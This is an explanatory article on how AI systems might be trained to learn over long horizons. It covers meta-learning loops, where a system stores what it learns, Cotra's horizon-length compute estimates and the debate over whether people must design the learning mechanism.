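# Training AI systems to learn over long horizons: gradient descent, human design and transfer from short tasks

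## What it means to train a learning mechanism

Long-horizon learning, in AI research, is learning that continues over weeks, months or years of experience, with later skills building on earlier ones. The horizon is the length of that experience, counted in steps or in time. People learn this way in most jobs, but current AI systems mostly do not. They learn a great deal before release, from more text than anyone could read, and comparatively little from the work they do afterwards. To improve on the job, a system needs a learning mechanism, which is whatever turns its experience into lasting changes in what it knows or can do. Examples include a rule for adjusting the numbers inside a neural network and a habit of writing notes and rereading them.

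Researchers disagree about where such a mechanism should come from. People could write it themselves or train it with gradient descent, the procedure behind most of what a modern AI system can do. But gradient descent needs many trials, and each trial of a slow learning process takes a long time.

### Training a skill and training the ability to learn

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random (*Teaching AI to learn*, in the AI publication Transformer), and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. To train the network, people first choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Calculus then gives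 the gradient, which describes how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many times on fresh data. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no single right next word. The model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the update makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

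Gradient descent gives a network one skill or many, but the procedure for acquiring them stays outside the network, in code that people wrote. A network may learn to translate French this way without becoming any faster at learning Basque.

Meta-learning aims to make a system learn more quickly. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales et al., 2020) defines it as improving a learning algorithm over multiple learning episodes. Read loosely, this definition includes much ordinary engineering, such as trying twenty learning rates and keeping the best one, as Hospedales and colleagues accept. They distinguish modern meta-learning by its explicit objective for the whole learning process and its end-to-end optimisation of that process against the objective.

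### The inner loop and the outer loop

Suppose a company hires an AI assistant as it would a new employee. On its first day the assistant knows a lot about accounting or programming in general but nothing about this company. The programming blogger ezyang (2026) imagines a coding model that reads code, talks to people, does projects, and slowly builds up context as a human hire would. After six months it should be better at the job than it was in its first week. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says human workers are valuable mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and become a little more efficient with practice, not because of their raw intelligence (quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*).

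The assistant's six months of learning are the inner loop. The outer loop is the slower process that scores the result and adjusts the way the assistant learns before the next attempt. Let ω stand for the learning mechanism, Dᵢ for everything that happens to the assistant at company i, and φᵢ for what the assistant has learned by the end. The inner loop computes φᵢ = A(ω, Dᵢ), where A runs the mechanism on the experience. The outer loop searches for the ω that minimises the average of Lᵢ(φᵢ), where Lᵢ measures how badly the assistant does company i's work after the six months. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a closely related formula, with one minimisation nested inside another. It also describes the usual test, in which the system is meta-trained on a variety of related tasks and then meta-tested on a task it has never seen, which for the assistant would be a new employer.

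*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cycle as sampling a task, running the inner loop on it, and optimising the algorithm to produce better behaviour. Often the inner loop changes some of a system's parameters, and the rest change only in the outer loop. For the assistant, the inner loop would change its knowledge of this firm's invoices, and only the outer loop would change its tendency to check whether an old note still holds.

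The learning mechanism an outer loop produces depends on how the loop scores learners. Hospedales and colleagues mention both learning speed and performance on new cases as possible objectives, and these can favour different learners. Scoring only the first week would favour an assistant that asks a lot of questions and copies down the answers. Scoring in month six could favour one that spends its early weeks studying how the company came to work as it does, even though it produces less during that time. But an outer loop needs many scores, and each month-six score takes about six months to obtain.

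The inner loop can learn without changing any weights. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The outer loop shaped the network's weights. The inner loop ran in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, so learning could continue with every weight frozen. The inner algorithm can also differ in kind from the outer one. Dasgupta and colleagues cite earlier networks of this type that had learned to adjust their own learning rates.

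Language models have a similar ability, called in-context learning, to adapt to the text they are reading without any change to their weights. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. A model given a few invoices marked with a company's own category codes can often code the next one correctly, but it loses this ability once the examples are no longer in the text it is reading.

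### Where a system can keep what it has learned

If the assistant is better in month six than in month one, something in it or around it must have changed. In current systems, that change can be in the weights, the context window, stored notes, the surrounding program or the tools.

A model can use a skill stored in its weights without looking anything up, but changing the weights takes suitable data and a full calculation of gradients. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, ranks the weights as the place that takes the most resources to write to and gives the most stable recall. The context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time, is nearly the reverse. Anything in it is available immediately, and anything that falls outside it is gone. Transformer reports windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words)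 for several models. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, but six months of emails, code, meetings and failed attempts could well exceed that. Hou and colleagues add that models use long contexts unevenly, so a fact can be in the window and still have no effect on the answer.

Stored notes live in files or a database outside the model, and the system copies relevant ones into the context window when needed. Notes are easy to write, and people can read and correct them, but they are only useful if the system finds them at the right moment. The surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, controls when the model runs, what standing instructions it receives and in what order the steps of a job happen. Changing one of those instructions can change the assistant's conduct in every later task. Tools can also preserve what the assistant has learned. For example, a script it wrote in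 its second month to reconcile two ledgers still works in its sixth. Hou and colleagues, who count notes, tools and instructions as parts of the harness, describe a general trade-off. As learning moves from the weights to external memory and then to the context window, it becomes easier to write and easier for people to interpret, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks.

Learning differs from effort on a single question because it persists. A model can do better on a question by generating many candidate answers and picking the best, but by Hou and colleagues' definition it has learned only if some result of that work affects its later behaviour. The kind of continual learning that matters for the assistant persists and builds up while the system is in use. In-context learning is a borderline case because it lasts only as long as the text does. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the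 real problems of continual learning?*, regards the sharp division between learning in context and learning in weights as an artefact of current design. Brains also have distinct memory systems, but those systems overlap across timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime.

Most released models keep their weights fixed between versions. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train, freeze, evaluate and deploy a model. Any user feedback they collect changes the weights only when they train the next version. The piece gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a user's code after a hundred corrections. A chatbot can recall a user's name without any change to its weights, because it looks the name up in text.

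Developers have reasons for the freeze. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would learn from hostile users too. Training on new material can also sharply degrade a network's performance on what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It is unclear how serious this remains in large models. Hou and colleagues report an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew worse as language models grew from one billion to seven billion weights. Lampinen cites contrary evidence, and argues that present training methods, which take a model through several very different stages, would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. That seems a good argument against the most pessimistic view. It does not show what six months of small daily updates would do, because developers carefully choose and blend the data for their training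 stages, while a working assistant would have to learn from whatever each day brought.

Some research systems do change their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model a broken version of itself to repair (discussed by Downes, 2026, under the same title). Larger models were better at repairing themselves, but repairing a fault that the experimenters introduced is a much narrower task than learning a job.

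### Three sources for the mechanism

The assistant needs a learning mechanism to determine what it writes to each of these places, and when. One view is that people must write this mechanism themselves, as they wrote the rule for gradient descent. Another is that gradient descent can find it, if developers train systems over spans long enough for learning along the way to improve performance. A third is that a mechanism trained on short tasks will carry over to long ones.

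The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, expects that somebody will eventually invent a full learning algorithm and write it in ordinary code. Irie and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, turned to meta-learning because they blame catastrophic forgetting on the learning algorithm rather than on a lack of room in the network. Their evidence is that a network which forgets one task while learning another can typically do both well if it trains on them together. On transfer from short tasks to long ones, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, study learned optimizers, which are small networks that replace hand-written update rules. Developers have mostly trained these optimizers on short runs, and the results often cannot compete with the hand-written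 rules. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as expecting that continued scaling will yield something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

In a sense, every real system mixes human design with gradient descent. Even when gradient descent finds the learning mechanism, people still provide the outer loop, the score and the places where memories can go. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, combines weights that change slowly and hold general reasoning with an optimised context that changes quickly and absorbs the details of a task. A company could likewise design a notes folder for its assistant and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant in what to write there. The disagreement is therefore over how much of the mechanism people need to specify, especially the part that determines what an experience was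 worth and how to build on it.

### Keeping track of information and building understanding

People use "continual learning" for two different achievements. One is remembering information, such as that a certain client wants invoices in euros or that the finance director approves anything above a certain sum. The other is building new understanding, as when the assistant works out why the company's sales forecasts keep going wrong, well enough to handle a product line nobody has forecast before. Byrnes separates losing track of information from failing to build new knowledge, and complains that discussion of language models focuses mostly on the former. *Prosaic Continual Learning* draws a similar distinction but is more optimistic. It argues that good notes and documentation can give a model the right information for its goals, while real gains in intelligence wait for the next generation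 of models.

An observer might find the two hard to tell apart, because both make the assistant better at familiar work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore sets criteria beyond immediate improvement. The gain should survive delay and interference from other material, the system should be able to revise what it learned when the world changes, and the learning should help with cases beyond the remembered ones.

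*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures the last of these demands. A system works through a series of stages, each with its own training material and test. Forward transfer is the system's accuracy on a stage just before it trains on that stage, minus the original model's accuracy on the same stage, averaged over all stages after the first. Forward transfer is positive if five months at the company leave the assistant better prepared for an unfamiliar project in the sixth. Backward transfer measures how much later stages improve or damage performance on earlier ones. In one experiment, a method that learns by rewriting the model's instructions gained almost 40% on questions about company finances, then lost nearly all of it after moving on to biology.

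*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of agent and found that present systems are not reliably good even at reusing what they have learned. Lampinen thinks the greatest weakness is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still cannot reliably learn an entirely new field as easily. Lampinen does not conclude that every ambitious use of AI must wait for this to change, since a model that learns a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician may still find something new in it.

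## How training cost grows with the horizon

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As part of the forecast, Cotra tried to estimate how much computation training would take, including when each score takes months of experience to obtain. The estimate is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Much of the later argument about long horizons goes back to one formula in that forecast.

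### Cotra's formula

The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. K × P^α is the number of data points needed for training. Cotra extrapolated this term from earlier training runs, and in a worked example set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. With that value of α, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience goes into one data point. F is how much computation the model does for each unit of experience.

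The unit of experience is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much as a person could in one second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses reading as an example. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, even if fast hardware does that in a thousandth of a second.

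H is the average amount of experience the model must process before anyone can tell, with reasonable confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. In next-word prediction, the model is scored on every word, so H is about a second. If a developer slightly changes how a company's assistant takes notes, and the change helps only when the assistant rereads those notes months later, H is several months.

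H can also differ from the length of the task. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra lists things that lengthen H, including sparse or noisy scores, chance in the outcomes, and rare but very important situations. An assistant might do well in month six because the company had an easy quarter, so the developer would have to look at many more companies before crediting the assistant's notes. Early signs of later performance shorten H. If the quality of an assistant's notes in its first week predicts its performance in month six, a developer can grade those notes without waiting for month six.

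H multiplies everything else in the formula, so cost rises in direct proportion to it.

### One second, one hour and one year

For a transformative model, Cotra's central estimates were F = 10¹⁶, about ten times what she thought the human brain computes in a second, and P = 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of H. The table below changes only the horizon. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

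| Effective horizon length | Training FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 13,000 |
| 1 hour (3,600 seconds) | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | 47 million |
| 1 year (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) | 2.1 × 10³⁸ | 400 billion |

Newer models have probably used more compute. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs of 2026, which closes very little of the gap. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would reach the top row of the table in about six years and the bottom row in about 17. Nesov expects growth to slow, with the largest runs using about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, still almost a billion times too little for the one-year horizon.

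Cotra did not know which row was right, and named H as her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her median estimates were about 10³¹ FLOP for horizons of up to 17 minutes, 3 × 10³⁴ for horizons of up to about 12 days, and 10³⁸ for longer ones. She combined whole probability distributions to get these medians, so they do not match the table exactly. All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

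Most real training mixes horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, H averages almost four days. The compute required then falls a hundredfold from the bottom row, to about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Cotra also modeled a mix of horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last, in which each horizon takes a fixed percentage of the data left over from the shorter ones. If that percentage is 80%, H averages 15 minutes. If it is 20%, H averages 4.4 years. Nobody has measured the percentage, and lowering it from 80% to 20% multiplies the compute required by about 150,000.

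### Why the ability to learn might need a long horizon

Cotra thought training on short horizons could automate much useful work. In a customer-service call, for instance, the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. She saw the ability to learn as the main exception.

Cotra reasoned that a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does, and that gradient descent was far less efficient. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals need a few years of practice. GPT-3 had done the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. Gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that people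 would soon design a learning rule as efficient as human learning, and she expected meta-learning to be necessary.

Cotra guessed at the horizon of that meta-learning by looking at how animals evolved to learn well. Under natural selection, a better way of learning spreads only as the animals that have it survive and leave more offspring. Over the relevant stretch of evolution, a generation probably lasted several months or years. If a slightly better learner needed that long to outcompete a slightly worse one, an outer loop might need about as much subjective time to distinguish two similar models. Cotra called this a naive default and said the true figure could be much lower. She was not assuming that training would take as much computation as evolution did, which is a separate hypothesis to which she gave much less weight.

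The argument is suggestive, but generation time measures how long feedback took in evolution, which may be much longer than it had to take. A mouse that learns quickly might show its advantage in one afternoon in a maze. In the wild, that advantage affects selection only through the mouse's offspring, but a developer can build the maze and test for it directly. The argument looks stronger for abilities whose benefits appear late, such as judging which of this month's lessons will still matter next year.

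Evolution also had fewer things to adjust. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which is tiny compared with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. When Cotra used the genome's size as the parameter count, the estimate came to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, even with horizons averaging around five years. She was quite sceptical that researchers could soon design a network so compact, since they would need much more specific knowledge of how a brain develops. She took somewhat more seriously the idea that the genome indicates how little of a model's training needs to be long-horizon. Either way, the compute needed for a long horizon depends on how much of the system has to be learned over that horizon, and people can reduce that amount by specifying more in advance.

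### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that she came close on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, or how much less computation developers need each year for the same result. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI showed about 200%, or a tripling. When the AI forecaster John Crox put the later data into a successor to Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

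If each operation achieves three times as much every year for six years, it ends up achieving about 700 times as much as in 2020. Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then be equivalent to almost 10³⁰ of Cotra's, which is within a factor of seven of the top row of the table. It would still be about 25,000 times too small for the one-hour row and 200 million times too small for the one-year row. These figures may understate the shortfall for long horizons, because researchers achieved the gains on the training problems they work on, and Cotra had warned that progress on narrow, well-defined benchmarks might overstate progress toward a transformative model.

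The review also compares Cotra's horizons with the length of the tasks that AI systems can now complete. It concludes that an H of seconds was too short, because models that handle such tasks have not turned out to be transformative, and that an H of years is probably too long. The evaluation organisation METR rates a software task by how long it would take a human expert, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The comparison is loose because METR's figure describes what a finished model can do, while effective horizon length describes how much experience each data point took in training. A model might manage a 12-hour task after training in which almost every score arrived within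 seconds or minutes. The growth in task length therefore doesn't show that long-horizon training now takes little compute, and may well mean that models have needed less of it than Cotra feared.

One of Cotra's smaller examples gives a more direct test. In 2020 she estimated the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She set H at one hour and assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. The answer was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she was using, and she thought this explained why nobody had done it. By the time she returned to video games in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, with no special training for the game. She thought that was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need.

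This is some evidence that a model can learn a game over many hours without a training run devoted to learning games. The evidence is limited because people have written a great deal about *Pokémon*, and a model may remember part of it. The card game *Slay the Spire* has been harder. Agents working inside a program built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, well below what Cotra would expect of a top player after 50 hours of practice.

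Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she thought AI could greatly speed up AI research without first becoming an efficient learner of new skills. She had not seen much evidence that long-horizon meta-learning itself was cheaper than she had estimated.

### Elapsed time and the problem of replay

The formula counts operations, and a developer can run more of them per day by buying more chips. More chips do less to shorten the time a long task takes. A language model training on existing text can process thousands of words in parallel because the text is already written. But an assistant's second month at a company depends on what it did in its first, so the months have to happen in order, however many assistants the developer runs at once.

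Suppose an outer loop makes 10,000 updates in sequence, and each requires a batch of assistants to complete a one-year lifetime. At human speed, this takes 10,000 years. If the assistants run a thousand times faster, each lifetime takes about nine hours and the whole process takes ten years. At that speed, shortening each lifetime to a month reduces the total to ten months. Cotra expected that long-horizon training would need models to run thousands of steps a second, and that people would be too slow to take part in more than a tiny proportion of it.

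Developers have been making training runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. However, a run that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can overtake one that has been going for years.

Running the model faster helps only if its surroundings can speed up too. A simulation can cover a year of a company's business in nine hours, but a real company has customers who take a week to reply and accounts that close once a month. Patel describes a related requirement in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). AI companies usually look for tasks with results that a computer can check, but he argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can reset it and run many attempts in parallel from exactly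 the same starting point.

Software is grindable because a thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a project with a missing feature and try to write it. Online shopping is much less so, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications for agents to practise on, but so far that takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks the difference in grindability helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary applications than at coding, though success is easy to check in both. Patel also gives other reasons, such as the shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video uses up, so the comparison cannot show how much grindability matters. Patel expects the difficulty with applications to fade once coding models can build faithful copies themselves.

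Elections, court cases and the growth of a business seem harder to copy. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same campaign a thousand times, changing one speech each time, to find out which decisions made the difference. This affects H directly, because an outer loop learns most from comparing two versions of a learner that began in the same situation. When every attempt has a different history, chance and circumstance can easily hide the effect of a small change, so each comparison takes more experience. For tasks like these, H could be longer than the task itself.

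AI Futures Project gives the example of video games that take ten hours each. Playing a billion of them would take ten billion hours. There are not a billion different video games, though a developer can run many copies of the ones that exist.

### Ways around the long horizon

The horizon length hypothesis says that the compute needed to learn a task depends on the task's horizon as well as the model's size. Balancing a pole on one hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so their horizons could differ by a factor of up to a hundred million. Pablo Villalobos reviewed the hypothesis for Epoch AI in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* and doubted that anyone could use it for forecasting, but he found some theoretical support for it. In reinforcement learning, the estimated gradient gets noisier as the horizon grows, and averaging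 the noise away takes proportionally more samples.

Researchers had published very different measurements of the exponent that relates data to model size, and some of the best-resourced teams in the field had probably got it wrong. If that exponent is hard to measure for ordinary training, the horizon of a task like running a company will be harder to measure. Villalobos thought that perhaps only a handful of organisations could measure the horizon at all, and only for existing training methods. Reasoning informally about the task instead tends to overestimate the horizon. Someone learning to run a company gets plenty of feedback within days, such as when a meeting goes badly or a supplier refuses a price. But nobody knows how to divide the skill into shorter- and longer-horizon parts, or how much each part matters.

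The other problem is that developers rarely train on a long task directly. They can use a curriculum, starting with easy versions of a task and working up to hard ones, or begin with a model that has already learned most of what it needs from something else, such as predicting text. Either approach can leave little training at the full horizon, in which case a calculation that applies the full horizon to every data point will overstate the cost. Villalobos described this conclusion as weak and left open the possibility that the hypothesis holds for fairly direct training. One suggestion was to split a training run into phases, each with its own horizon, and estimate their costs separately.

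Cotra had expected some of these savings. People can reward behaviour now because they know it will pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A long-horizon lesson may also be very simple. In one of her examples, a simulated body must learn to control many muscles and discover that walking left for 10,000 steps brings a reward. It needs a huge number of short data points to learn to walk but very few long ones to learn to keep going left, so the average horizon stays short. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 may have worked similarly. It trained with a horizon of about two minutes, far less than a full game, and its excellent close combat made up for mediocre long-range strategy.

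Long projects can also be split into shorter ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra observes that few tasks seem to inherently take a year, the way fixing one simple bug takes about an hour. A large software project might consist of jobs that take a few weeks each, which different agents could do with good records and no long memory of their own. She doubts that this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. Splitting the work also seems to suit doing a job better than learning one, because an assistant in its sixth month is supposed to draw on its experience from the first five, which a new agent with a well-written ticket cannot do.

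Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, rejects the hypothesis more completely. Cannell argues that if horizon length determined how much compute training takes, it would appear in deep-learning papers, and researchers who study how performance grows with scale would have to include it in their equations. Cannell grants that it might stand for something real, such as the scarcity of rewards in reinforcement learning, but says brains and advanced networks get around this by learning to predict what they will see next, which gives them constant feedback. If the long horizon came from meta-learning, Cannell adds, developers could do without meta-learning, and large networks might also develop some of it internally with no extra compute.

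The objection is a good argument against treating Cotra's formula as a general law of training, but it is weaker for a system that must keep learning for months. Most research on scale has studied next-word prediction and similar problems, where H is short by construction, so it would not have revealed the effect of a long H. Constant feedback on predictions also does not directly measure how well a system built on its experience over half a year. Cannell may be right that scale alone produces this ability, but it would take controlled experiments on longer and shorter tasks to show it.

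### How many long tests are affordable

Suppose a developer can find out whether a learning mechanism works over a year only by running it for a year. Then each test costs a year's worth of computation, and nothing in Villalobos's or Cannell's argument makes that one test cheaper. Their objections concern how many such tests a developer needs. (The gradient from each one may also be noisy or biased, which is a separate difficulty.)

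In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra estimates that running a frontier model takes perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At about five tokens per subjective second, one subjective year takes around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute used to train Grok 4 would then cover about eight million years of experience, leaving aside the compute needed to calculate gradients and simulate the company. If the model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, it has about 2 × 10¹¹ parameters. By Cotra's formula, it would need nearly two trillion year-long data points, about 240,000 times as many as that compute would cover.

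Training a whole model on year-long tests is therefore far from feasible. Using a few million of them to adjust a model that has learned nearly everything else from shorter experience might be feasible, at least in terms of computation. Whether a few million would be enough depends on how much of the learning mechanism people have already written or the model has already learned from short tasks. For much real work, though, the developer would run out of test environments before running out of chips. Software projects and video games are easy to copy and reset, but a developer can't copy a company, along with its customers and competitors, and rerun the same year with an assistant in it.

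## The case that people must design the mechanism

When long tests are scarce, an outer loop has little to learn from. Steven Byrnes concludes that people will have to design the learning mechanism themselves, and that automated search will do little more than tune it. He made this case for learning algorithms in general in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), and in 2026 he added a narrower argument about models that learn by imitation. Byrnes expects any system that deserves to be called artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be able to build an understanding of a subject that is new to it, and perhaps to everyone.

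### Which algorithms suit automated search

Evolution is the obvious precedent for finding a learning algorithm by search. Natural selection edited genomes until they produced brains that learn, and gradient descent might likewise edit a network until it learns by itself. Byrnes objects to this picture only when an automated search looks for an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work (so people cannot say how the result operates), and the finished algorithm can build new understanding with the search switched off. The objection does not cover a project that only tunes a learning rate, because people still do the design work, or a system whose weights keep changing in use, because the search is never switched off. Byrnes thinks AGI could well involve either.

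He prefers an analogy he calls "genome = code", in which the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run an agent, such as one that plays Pac-Man. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, the adult to the trained agent, and evolution to the engineers. On this analogy, the company assistant's six months on the job would continue its training run, under a learning rule that people wrote.

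Byrnes also thinks that search suits algorithms that take little compute to run, so that it can try them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture the shape and colour of trucks along with everything else a picture might contain. A learning algorithm meets neither, because it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and rests on a few general principles, such as following a gradient or expecting things seen before to appear again.

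In 2021, the historical evidence seemed to favor human design. Byrnes could name no major learning algorithm that an automated search had discovered, and engineers had built aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, without evolving anything. A commenter replied that machine learning differs from aeronautics because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and Byrnes conceded that such comparisons "only go so far". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a different comparison with aircraft. They fly without flapping their wings, so AI systems with large enough context windows and good enough retrieval might manage without changing their weights as brains do. The history of flight seems to settle little here, since it can support such different conclusions.

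Another commenter objected that researchers had already used search to find learning rules. In 2021 work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, for example, a search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard rule that corrects each prediction of future reward using a slightly later one. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen one formula out of at most 2¹⁰⁴, so it had supplied at most 104 bits of the design, and that the researchers had deliberately made the set of candidates broad enough to include known algorithms. The formula then went into what was probably thousands of lines of human-written code. Other projects leave more of the design to search. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, for example, trains a network to find its own way of avoiding forgetting.

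Counting bits also shows why slow tests worry Byrnes. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 versions of a learning mechanism in parallel for a month and keeps the best one. That choice supplies about ten bits of design information (log₂ 1,000). Byrnes guesses that specifying how the regions of a brain-like learner connect would take hundreds or low thousands of bits. At ten bits a month, a thousand bits would take more than eight years, though some could come from neuroanatomy or an engineer's sense of what is reasonable instead of from tests.

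This calculation applies to a search that only selects the best candidates. Gradient descent can get a separate correction for every weight from a single test, so it could extract far more information, provided the gradient stays accurate over the whole learning process.

### Five ways to build up understanding

Byrnes divides the possibilities according to what does the learning once a system is in use, and where its initial knowledge comes from.

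| Arrangement | What builds new knowledge in use | Initial knowledge | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training never stops | The human-written learning rule and the trained model together | Whatever the same rule has built so far | Very plausible |
| Search restarts the learner from nothing after every edit | The trained learner alone | None | Too slow for search to lead the design |
| Search keeps the learner's knowledge between edits | The trained learner alone | Copied from the previous version | People must design the store of knowledge |
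| People supply the knowledge | The trained learner alone | Written by hand | People have already done much of the design |
| Search supplies both knowledge and a way to extend it | The trained learner alone | Found by the search | The best hope for the evolution analogy, but unlikely |

Byrnes places human evolution in the second row. The genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows, so people acquire nearly all their knowledge after birth. An early AI system that learned this way would probably need weeks or months per attempt, perhaps more than a year. Byrnes finds it implausible that programmers would wait decades while an outer loop made one edit at a time. They would instead look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and try a small test, and in doing so they would be designing the learner themselves.

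Keeping the knowledge between edits would save most of that time. But then the search has to change the learning rule without damaging the knowledge, and Byrnes thinks people would have to design the system to keep the two separate. A commenter suggested letting an evolutionary search copy pieces of a learned brain into its offspring. Byrnes answered that if nobody knows which pieces hold knowledge and which hold the learning rule, the search will sometimes edit the wrong ones, and that some pieces may hold both.

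That difficulty is real, but language models show that it is not necessarily insurmountable. Gradient descent gives them both knowledge and an ability to learn in context, in the same weights, without an engineer having to separate the two. They are a partial example of the table's last row. Byrnes called that row probably the weakest part of his argument, and gave two reasons to think language models would not become much fuller examples of it.

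### Solving the same problem twice

Suppose a model in training sees the claim that demand curves usually slope down, and also the claim that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. Gradient descent changes the model's weights until the model has a more sophisticated view that fits both. If the model first sees the conflict after release, when its weights are frozen, it has to reach that view through its activations. The same job therefore needs two quite different procedures. People wrote gradient descent, which stores its results in weights, but gradient descent had to discover the procedure that stores its results in activations.

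A brain uses the same procedure both times. Byrnes regards the open-ended building of understanding as more or less the core problem of AGI, so he thinks developers are unlikely to solve it twice. Once they had a training rule that could build understanding in this way, they could keep running it.

His other reason is that the more a model already knows, the less it gains in training from being good at learning. If it is trained by being given a biology textbook and then a quiz, it can do well by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much biology, but a developer who wants a knowledgeable assistant can't impose the same limit. The developer could reward learning by setting quizzes on invented material, such as the category codes of a fictional company, but it is much easier to invent new codes than a new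 science as deep as biology.

In a comment on the essay, Rohin pointed out that GPT-3 already had a second procedure, in-context learning. Byrnes saw this as recombining ideas the model already had. People do the same when they see a banana hat for the first time and know roughly what it weighs and how to wear it. They can't learn linear algebra that way, because it has too many new concepts that build on one another.

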